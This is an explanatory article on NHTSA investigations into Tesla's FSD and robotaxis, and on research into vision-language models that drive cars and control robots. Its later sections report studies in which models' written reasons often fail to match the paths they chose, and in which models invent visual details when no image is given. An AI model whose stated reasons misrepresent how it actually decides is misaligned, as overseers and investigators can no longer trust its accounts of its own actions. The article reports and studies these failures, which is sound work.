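Waymo's cars waited for a remote human when they needed help with unlit traffic lights in San Francisco. Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system, relies on the driver to correct its mistakes. FSD had 1.7 million paying customers by December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026).

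Tesla also runs a much smaller driverless robotaxi service. The service includes the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals that entered commercial use in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

When FSD (Supervised) makes a mistake, NHTSA has to consider whether the driver had a fair chance to correct it. A robotaxi has no driver to correct its mistakes. Of the four NHTSA cases below, the first three concern driver assistance and the last concerns robotaxis.

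| NHTSA case | Subject | Vehicles | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA26002 | FSD in glare, fog and dust | 3,203,754 | One of Tesla's answers due 23 September 2026 |
| PE22002 | Braking for no visible reason | 695,000 | Closed 29 June 2026 without action by Tesla |
| PE25012 | Red lights and wrong lanes | 2,882,566 | Deadline extension granted 20 March 2026 |
| DP26010 | Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Petition opened 9 October 2026 |

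### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and moved to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this system in October 2024, after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

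By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

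A late alert is almost useless at high speed. Suppose a car is doing 70 mph towards a stopped vehicle, and its driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 148 m in total to stop, so the alert has to come at least 4.7 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. If it comes only one second before, the car hits the vehicle before the driver starts braking.

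Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. According to NHTSA's closing summary of the earlier evaluation, Tesla's own analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. The Associated Press (2026) went further and reported that the update would have prevented those three, which would still leave six.

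Nine crashes is a small number for 3.2 million vehicles, and probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD drives in fog or glare, so there is no crash rate to compare with that of human drivers in the same conditions.

The investigation is also hard for outsiders to follow. Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of one 2025 reply, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

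### How a network can judge its own reliability

A neural network that classifies part of an image gives each possible label a raw score and turns the scores into confidences. A common formula, called softmax, is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_i is the raw score for label i and the sum covers every label the network knows. If a stretch of road scores 4 for "clear" and 0 for "vehicle", the network's confidence in "clear" is 98%. The confidences always add up to 100%. A network with only these two labels therefore has no way to report that the image shows too little to decide.

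Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the network is right. A network is calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

so that 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right. To measure how far a network falls short, engineers sort N outputs into groups of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |a_b − c_b|

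Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b, a_b is the share of them that are right, and c_b is their average confidence.

A network can have a low average calibration error and still be dangerously overconfident in glare. Suppose it makes 950 judgements in clear weather with 99% confidence, and 99% are right. It makes another 50 in glare with 95% confidence, but only 60% are right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75%. But in glare the network is wrong 40% of the time, eight times as often as its confidence implies.

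Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, which they choose using test data. A temperature of 2 would lower the 98% above to 88%. But the same constant applies in clear weather and in glare, so it can't correct an error that occurs only in glare.

A detector can produce a confident output from a blinded camera because an image with no visible vehicle looks much like an image of an empty road. Low sun can saturate pixels, so they record white whatever is in front of them. Fog and dust lower the contrast until a car's outline fades into the background. If the detector finds none of the edges, lights or shapes typical of a vehicle, it gives "vehicle" a low score, just as it would on an empty road.

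An empty object list is therefore weaker evidence of a clear road when visibility is poor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a vehicle is ahead, and the detector never reports one that isn't there. If it misses one vehicle in 1,000 in clear air, an empty list lowers that chance to about 0.01%. If glare makes it miss 80% of vehicles, an empty list lowers the chance only to about 8%, which is roughly 700 times higher. The planner receives the same empty list in both cases, so it can't distinguish them without separate information about the glare.

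One possible source of that information is a check for out-of-distribution input, meaning images unlike the training data. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features. Engineers can record the average μ of these features over the training images and their spread, as a covariance matrix Σ, and then measure how far the features z of a new image lie from the average:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

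The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to deviations in features that varied little during training. If D² exceeds a threshold, the software treats the network's output as unreliable. Engineers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

Both methods can fail in glare. Low sun is common, so a large fleet's training data probably contains plenty of it, and an image can be familiar even when it shows almost nothing of the road. Networks trained on similar data may also agree on the same wrong answer. A more direct method is to train a classifier on labelled examples of fog, glare and dust. Tesla seems to have done something like this, because in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) NHTSA names two detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for their training examples, cut-off points and error counts.

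The cut-off is hard to choose because dangerous visibility is rare. Suppose it occurs in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes, and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others, produces about ten false alarms for each real one. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A stricter cut-off would produce fewer false alarms, but some real warnings would come late or not at all.

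In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A silent yellow message is a poor warning for a driver who isn't looking at the screen, though too many false alarms would be an understandable reason for the change.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Radar works in conditions that impair cameras, because its radio waves pass through fog and dust and do not depend on daylight. This is one reason NHTSA is interested in an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had handed over the document earlier in the investigation, and in July 2026 NHTSA demanded the emails, meeting notes and test records behind it.

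Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets NHTSA's demand for the document as a challenge to Tesla's decision to remove radar. NHTSA called the document "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. But its contents are not public, and it could be anything from one engineer's argument to a full set of test results.

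The Associated Press reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar, which costs more than cameras, as unnecessary. The engineering case for using only cameras is stronger than his dismissal and the price difference suggest. People drive mainly by sight, and cameras can read signs and signal colours that radar can't. Each extra sensor also adds false detections, and the software must resolve conflicts between sensors' readings. A similar conflict led Uber to switch off Volvo's emergency braking.

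Tesla also says it has solved the problem of glare with "direct photon-counting," a capability it described on an earnings call in April 2025. The phrase suggests that the network uses the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail in very bright or dark areas. But software cannot recover detail from a pixel that has already reached its maximum reading, and fog scatters light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature and whether it would have helped in the nine crashes.

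Musk has admitted that small, dark animals on grey asphalt are hard to detect at night, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The article contrasts Tesla's approach with Waymo's, which combines 13 cameras with four lidars and six radars.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both fail for the same reason. If a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the misses have a cause that defeats both sensors, such as a lorry hiding the object or a fault in software they share. If q is each sensor's miss rate and β is the share of misses with a common cause, then

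P(both miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

For q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this comes to about one in 10,000, which is 100 times worse than with independent sensors but ten times better than with one sensor alone. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common causes, so a third sensor with the same weakness would add little. Lidar shares a weakness with cameras in thick fog because it also uses light.

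Critics of Tesla's camera-only approach have the stronger argument about fog, dust and low sun, where radar should be least likely to fail at the same time as cameras. Tesla could respond with measurements. NHTSA has asked the company for the maximum distance at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Extra sensors help much less when the planner makes a bad choice. In San Antonio, a Waymo car with cameras, radar and lidar detected floodwater but still drove into it.

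### Phantom braking

Tesla's move to cameras alone also coincided with complaints of the opposite error. From late 2021, owners reported that their cars braked suddenly on open roads, a problem that became known as phantom braking. NHTSA had received 314 complaints by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation into 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. When it closed the case, it had counted about 25,900 incidents, mostly from Tesla's own records, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

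Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although its lane was clear. Slowing by 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², half that of the hard braking assumed above. Many drivers described sunny conditions and shadows on the road. A camera system can mistake a shadow for an obstacle, but a shadow produces no radar echo.

NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with the removal of radar, but it did not establish how the removal could have caused it. Some of the complaints were about Tesla's adaptive cruise control or its simpler driver-assistance system, Autopilot, rather than FSD.

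Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking. Reports of it fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaints had risen with news coverage, so part of the decline may reflect fading attention, but a fall this steep probably means that the braking became much rarer. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

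Drivers could easily correct this error by pressing the accelerator when they felt the car slow down and saw that the road was empty. But when FSD misses a vehicle in fog, the car continues at the same speed, so the driver feels nothing unusual.

A change that stops a car from braking for shadows can also make it miss a faint object in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and any resulting rise in missed detections. Tesla asked for six more weeks to complete this answer, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September.

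### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into cars that broke traffic law while using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Six of the crashes happened after a car entered a junction against a red light. In other incidents, cars turned into opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road despite wrong-way signs.

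Radar and lidar would not have helped with the red lights, since neither measures the colour of a signal. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a local cause, such as unusually placed signals or a map error. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. As with Waymo's closed freeways, a fix for one location doesn't show that the software will work at similar junctions elsewhere.

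Some cars stopped completely at the red light and then drove on. The software had presumably detected a reason to stop, so it may later have misread the signal, followed a green light meant for another lane or made a planning error. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks for a timeline of each crash, including the signal state the software perceived, any conflict with its map and the movement it planned. Those records would help distinguish perception errors from reasoning errors.

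NHTSA is particularly interested in whether drivers had time to intervene. A car approaching a red light at 40 mph must start braking about 53 m before the stop line if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², but can wait until 23 m if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². A driver who expects FSD to brake gently has no reason to worry until the car passes the 53 m mark, and must be braking hard by the 23 m mark. The car covers the 30 m between them in 1.7 seconds, which is barely enough time for an attentive person to notice that something is wrong and react.

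A sudden swerve into an opposing lane may leave the driver even less time to react. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning before it acted. Tesla says the driver remains responsible at all times, a position that is easier to defend for slow mistakes than for sudden ones.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. The investigation also covers railway crossings. NHTSA extended Tesla's deadlines in January and March 2026, granting the second extension in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The case still appears to be a preliminary evaluation.

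The school-zone petitioner alleges that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA lists four incidents and no crashes. It opened the petition on 9 October 2026 to decide whether a defect investigation is warranted, and does not appear to have made a decision.

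Three videos are weak evidence of a pattern, but this kind of speeding should be easy to check in the cars' logs. School-zone speed limits often apply only at certain hours or while lights flash. A car can therefore read the sign's number correctly but miss that the limit is in force, and no one in a driverless robotaxi is responsible for catching the mistake.

### When the driver stops watching

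On the night of 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into closed lanes marked by flares and cones on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It hit a patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Digital Trends (2026) reported that investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact.

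In other crashes too, it is unclear whether FSD was on. In June 2024 a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California. Its driver said he had been using a "self-drive" mode while on his phone, but police did not confirm whether Autopilot or FSD was on. In Florida, another driver died after his Model 3 stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4. Tesla's data indicated that driver assistance was engaged (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using*), but it is unclear whether this was FSD or Autopilot. State troopers couldn't explain why the car had stopped.

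The Fairfield crash is evidence about FSD and its driver-monitoring system only if FSD was driving. In that case, FSD failed to respond to a marked closure, and the monitoring system failed to deal with a sleeping man. A driver has an obvious motive to blame the software, but the car's logs could show whether FSD was on.

The California Highway Patrol stressed after the crash that technology does not relieve drivers of their responsibility. That is the right rule for drivers, but automation complacency, which also contributed to the crash in Tempe, makes it a weak safeguard. If FSD makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, one gets through every 100,000 miles. If Tesla then makes the software ten times more reliable, the driver gets a tenth as many reminders to pay attention. If the driver relaxes as a result and catches only 90% of the mistakes, one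 still gets through every 100,000 miles.

Tesla's publicity may encourage drivers to pay less attention. In its July request, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked about texting while using FSD, Musk replied that it was allowed "depending on context of surrounding traffic". NHTSA noted that drivers in the nine visibility crashes may not have known that the software could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

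A cabin camera is supposed to catch inattentive drivers. Digital Trends reported that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Because many drivers put on sunglasses in low sun, glare can weaken the outward cameras at the same time as the monitoring of the driver, who is the software's backup.

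In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that involved Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The case concerned a different product and an older design, so a jury might treat FSD differently. But it shows that a manufacturer can be held partly responsible even when the driver has a legal duty to supervise.

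Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion, introduced in September 2026, will make blame for crashes harder to assign. It can switch FSD on by itself when a frontal collision is imminent or the driver seems inattentive, according to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026). While it is active, the accelerator has little effect and light braking won't cancel the manoeuvre, so the driver has to turn the wheel firmly to regain control. The feature may well prevent crashes, but when one does happen, investigators will need the logs to tell whether the driver or the software was in control during the last second.

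## Models that reason in language: experiments with cars and robots

When NHTSA investigated why Teslas ran red lights, it had to ask the company what signal its software had perceived and what movement it had planned. Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in images and text and produce movements, often writing out a reason first. These explanations appear to make such questions easier to answer, but in experiments published in 2025 and 2026 they often had little to do with the path the model chose, and related models that only describe scenes reported things that were not there.

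### From camera frames to a path

Hu and colleagues write the process as two functions, one inside the other:

a = H(F(x))

The input x usually includes frames from several cameras, the car's speed and steering angle, and a text instruction such as "turn left". F is a large model that handles both images and language, and H turns F's output into a movement, a.

Inside F, a vision encoder converts each frame into lists of numbers, and a connecting network translates them into the form that the language model uses for words. The model then writes its reason one word at a time. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words:

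P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = Π P(w_k | x, w₁ … w_(k−1))

Each word depends on the input x and on the words before it, and the dependence on earlier words can lead to hallucinations. After "a pedestrian is entering the", the word "crosswalk" is likely regardless of what the cameras show. Once the text mentions a pedestrian, the words that follow build on that mention, even if no pedestrian is there.

The model then produces the path, often as a handful of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds. Designs differ in how the text can affect those points. The research model AutoVLA writes its reason and then, in the same sequence, codes for movements. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write one sentence, and a second network, which draws on the language model's internal state, refines random noise into a path. Neither design forces the path to follow the text, so a model can describe the scene correctly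 and still choose a path that doesn't fit the description. The description can also be wrong, for example by inventing a green light or leaving out a cyclist.

Little is publicly known about which cars on the road use such models. Waymo says its driving system includes a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. Tesla and Wayve train their networks end to end, but such networks do not necessarily reason in words. Neither Waymo nor federal investigators have publicly traced the school bus, flood or freeway failures to a language model. The driving experiments below used research models in simulators or on recorded drives.

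### Answers without an image

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about images but do not steer. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about 19,200 frames. They tested the models with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, a water splash or a failed camera, and with no image at all. The models did about as well without an image as with a clean one, and when they had no image, they supported their answers with plausible but made-up visual details.

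Part of the explanation is that driving data are repetitive. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues used to build their benchmark, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement, so a model could score 78.6% on those questions by always giving that answer, without using any images. If a model has learned how common that answer is, even an image that suggests a turn may not change its best guess. For example, if a blurred image is three times as likely when the car is about to turn as when it is going straight, the odds of a turn are 0.214 × 3 to 0.786, which is a probability of about 45%, and "going straight" is still the better guess.

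Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for this reason, and they blame weak scoring methods as well as the models. The experiment therefore casts at least as much doubt on the tests as on the models, because if a model can pass without an image, its score is little evidence that it can see. The models are about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

The models could detect damage in images to some extent, but they reported it only when prompted about it directly. A car's software could send a separate prompt about damage before relying on a model's description of an image. This would address problems like the one Tesla's cameras have in glare.

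### Using disagreement to find invented details

Another way to catch a hallucination is to collect several descriptions of the same scene and look for the one that differs from the rest. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this without access to the models' internals or to a correct description.

Their method first converts each caption into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that captions with similar meanings get similar lists. It stacks the lists into a table M, with one row per caption. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then finds the patterns that the rows share. The method keeps the fewest patterns that account for 95% of the table's total squared size and rebuilds the table from them. The rebuilt table R is the consensus, and the score of caption i is its distance from that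 consensus:

h_i = ‖M_i − R_i‖

The caption with the lowest score wins.

In a simple example, each caption gets a row of five numbers, one each for the street, parked cars, trees, a pedestrian and a bus, in that order. A number is 1 if the caption mentions that item and 0 if it doesn't. Three captions mention everything except the bus, so their rows are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). A fourth caption adds a bus that isn't there, so its row is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

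One pattern accounts for about 96% of this table, so the method keeps only that pattern and rebuilds the table from it. In the rebuilt table, the first three rows have about 0.98 for each shared item and 0.26 for the bus, while the fourth has about 1.05 and 0.27. The three accurate captions are therefore 0.26 from the consensus, and the caption with the invented bus is 0.73 away.

| Captions that mention the bus | Score of captions without the bus | Score of captions with the bus |
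|---|---|---|
| One of four | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Three of four | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| All four | None to score | 0 |

If three of the four captions mention the nonexistent bus, the accurate one scores worst. If all four mention it, their rows are identical, so one pattern reproduces them perfectly and every caption scores zero. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct an error that all the models share.

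The method also cannot distinguish a made-up object from a real one that only one caption mentions. If, instead of the bus, one caption alone mentioned a child who really was standing between the parked cars, the arithmetic would be the same and the method would rank the most important caption last.

Long and colleagues tested the method on 300 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with captions from three small models. They shrank the images to provoke more errors. Single captions were free of hallucinations 71% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. When the method selected from the pooled captions of all three, this rose to 87%. A rival method, in which each model revises its caption given the other models' captions, reached 79% to 82%.

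This is a real gain, but one of their published examples shows how rough the score is. Two captions from the same model were identical except that one said "street scene" and the other "street", yet they scored 0.086 and 0.058. The lowest score, 0.050, went to a vague caption about parked cars, a person near the kerb and light traffic. A vague caption contains few claims that could be false, and the test did not penalise omissions. That is the wrong incentive for a car, because in the simulated junction crossings described earlier, missed vehicles raised the odds of a collision far more than phantom ones.

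### Two instructions for the same scene

A passenger may want to tell a car to turn left or park in a particular space. Engineers might also want to use written instructions as a safeguard, for example by telling a model to stay out of closed lanes. Both uses work only if the instructions change what the car does.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a car follows instructions by running each scene twice with conflicting instructions, such as turning left and going straight. The starting positions, camera inputs and random seed were the same, and both manoeuvres were safe and possible. A car that always turns left succeeds in one run and fails in the other, so only success in both runs is good evidence that the car followed the instructions.

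In a driving simulator, six models each attempted 64 such pairs in three wordings, or 384 runs per model. LMDrive completed the most instructions, 12.2%, but no pairs. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 8.1% of instructions and SimLingo 7.8%, and each completed 1% of pairs. In 93.2% of all successful runs, the model failed the other instruction in the pair (You et al.).

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models succeeded so rarely. At these success rates, about 91% of successes would lack a counterpart even if the outcomes of the two runs were unrelated. The low success rates are stronger evidence against the models. The tasks were feasible, since software with access to the full details of each scene completed both halves of every pair.

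LMDrive's results suggest that it tends to make the same manoeuvre whatever the instruction. It completed 14 instructions in all three wordings but never managed the opposite manoeuvre. Alpamayo 1.5 behaved similarly in a reconstruction of a real road, where it was told to keep its lane in one run and move left in the other. It earned a full driving score both times but never changed lanes. Across all 30 pairs of reconstructed scenes, it had no collisions and never left the road, but it never completed both instructions in a pair. A good driving score therefore doesn't show that a car will follow instructions.

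Some runs that failed the strict criteria were partly successful. A parking run, for example, passed only if the car ended up inside the right space, at a valid angle and stationary for long enough. Under looser criteria, SimLingo completed 36% of pairs in the simulator and Alpamayo 1.5 completed 31%, so the words did have some influence. Alpamayo may have been at a disadvantage in the simulator because its training data came from Nvidia's real cars. But in the reconstructed scenes, no model completed more than 7% of pairs even under the looser criteria.

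### Written reasons and chosen paths

An explanation can fit a manoeuvre without having caused it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link by editing a model's reason while leaving the images unchanged. In one kind of edit, they changed the written decision from a nudge left around a lorry to a nudge right. In another, they deleted the reason entirely.

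They measured the effect as the average distance between the points of the original path and the points of the new one:

D = (1/n) Σ |w_k − w′_k|

Any change in wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results for three models on 349 recorded driving events. Its last column shows how often the path ended on the side the model had named, in a separate check on unedited reasons.

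| Model | Cameras blanked | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 2.58 m | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 3.24 m | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 3.28 m | Under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 71 of 155 |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the content of its reasons, yet rewriting its decision moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Removing AutoVLA's reason moved its path more than changing the reason did. In a test on another dataset, a fourth model, ORION, showed no measurable response to a rewritten decision.

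A car that responds only weakly to false text isn't necessarily dangerous. If the edited reason says the road is clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should follow the cameras. But the weak response also makes the text a poor explanation of the car's driving, because the car would have taken nearly the same path with a different reason.

The last column avoids this objection because nobody had edited those reasons. The two Alpamayo models' paths ended on the side named in the reason about half the time, no better than chance. Bends in the road could explain some of the mismatches, since a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend may still end up to the left, but they probably don't explain all of them. If the paths had followed the stated directions, those labelled "left" and "right" should at least have differed on average, yet Alpamayo-1.5's typical end points for the two were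 only 1 cm apart.

AutoVLA's 89% agreement between words and movements is much higher, but the stated reason may not have guided the car. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn. This would explain why its words and movements usually matched even though changing the words had little effect.

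Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove the object named as the reason in a model's explanation, such as a stopped lorry. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match them. For these models, the text seems to be better evidence of what the model detected in the scene than of why the car moved as it did.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. The researchers asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car. At a junction, for instance, a green light is why the car proceeds, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter if she stepped out, and a van parked to one side is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four models scored worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the researchers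 counted answers in the wrong format as errors.

Models that answered questions more accurately were not noticeably better at predicting the path a human driver had taken. The correlation between question accuracy and path error was −0.1, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. This result is therefore much weaker evidence than the direct edits by Manalu and colleagues.

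Training may be able to strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its actions. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a model's performance from reasoning that reflects how it actually decides, and a model can have the first without the second. Their training method made reasoning 4% more faithful than a leading method for aligning words with actions, and 18% more faithful than training on path error alone, while driving performance stayed competitive. The 4% improvement is modest, but the result suggests that developers can get more faithful explanations without giving up much driving performance.

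### Language models in control of robots

Robots raise the same problems, with the added difficulty of controlling a body. In 2022 Google released SayCan, a system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A plan like this can contain a hallucination before the robot moves. Even if there is no rag in the room, "pick up the rag" is a likely next step for the model to write, especially if the instruction mentions a rag. The robot needs to check with its cameras that the object exists and be able to say if it doesn't.

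Newer models can also control movements more directly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

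Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first among nine models and succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It scored 71.0 out of 100, which includes credit for unfinished tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. The models wrote code that directed the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced.

Results varied widely between tasks. Astra got full marks on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. If full marks mean ten successes out of ten, Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at those four tasks but in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the others. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

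Their main weakness was grasping. Every time a robot managed to put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once even though the researchers had told them it was fragile, so the warning did not reliably make the robot's movements gentle enough.

This weakness is clearer in longer jobs. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* describes a test called Robots' Last Exam, in which nine models attempted 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them with free-floating grippers and a movable camera, but no model completed any with a simulated robot body. Fable 5.2 did much better on short, separate tasks, finishing 46 of 80, or 57.5%. If each step of a five-step job succeeded at that rate, independently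 of the others, the whole job would succeed about 6% of the time.

None of these tests included a crowd or a street. They measure whether a robot can do a chore, and provide little evidence of whether it would keep its arms away from a passer-by.

### Rare scenes and slow answers

The best argument for language models in cars is that they have learned about far more than driving. Engineers can't collect examples of every unusual scene, as Waymo's series of narrow fixes showed, but a model trained on a large part of the internet has probably been trained on descriptions of floods, street parades and rolling roadblocks. In principle, it could apply that knowledge the first time the car encounters one.

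Robot tests offer some support for this. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra excelled at tasks where general knowledge helped, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that specialised robot models had the opposite strengths, and notes that a few more precision tasks could have moved Astra out of first place.

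Training a general-purpose model to drive can weaken the broad knowledge that makes it useful. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from. The driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect. The losses were largest where training had rewarded reasoning for leading to the recorded path, and smallest where it had graded the answers separately. Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest loss, so a driving model built around a language model can't be assumed to keep that model's broad knowledge.

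Delay is a more immediate obstacle. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on several robots. They estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints directly requires about 83 decisions per second, but the models managed only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Even when they paused the simulation while the models worked, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the ground. The models did much better when they gave general directions to a separate network trained to move the robot.

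An Nvidia test shows the same trade-off between knowledge and speed. GPT-6 Astra completed 66.3% of simulated handling tasks when it controlled the robot directly, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Two specialised models that Nvidia ran itself completed 36.8% and 28.0%. But Astra took about 18.6 seconds per decision, while the specialised models took milliseconds.

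Better software around a model can recover some of the lost time. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. New control software let it send commands in batches, without waiting for another response after each one. With the same model, the typical time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes, and successes rose from five to ten out of ten. This works for bottles on a table, but on a street the scene may change before the robot has carried out a batch.

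Models built for driving are smaller and faster than Astra, but Hu and colleagues still list delay as a central problem. At 40 mph, an answer that takes two seconds can help with a flooded road visible 150 m ahead but comes too late for a person who steps out from behind a van.

One compromise is to let a fast system drive while a slower language model advises it, as Waymo says its software does. But when Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a network trained to control a robot arm, the combined system did worse overall than the network alone. The best supervisors brought it close to the network's performance and helped with some tasks that the network could not do by itself.

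Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the language model to requests to slow down, take another route or get help. A hallucination would then delay the car and perhaps block traffic, but it could cause a collision if the model could also report a crossing as clear.

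## Humanoid robots among pedestrians

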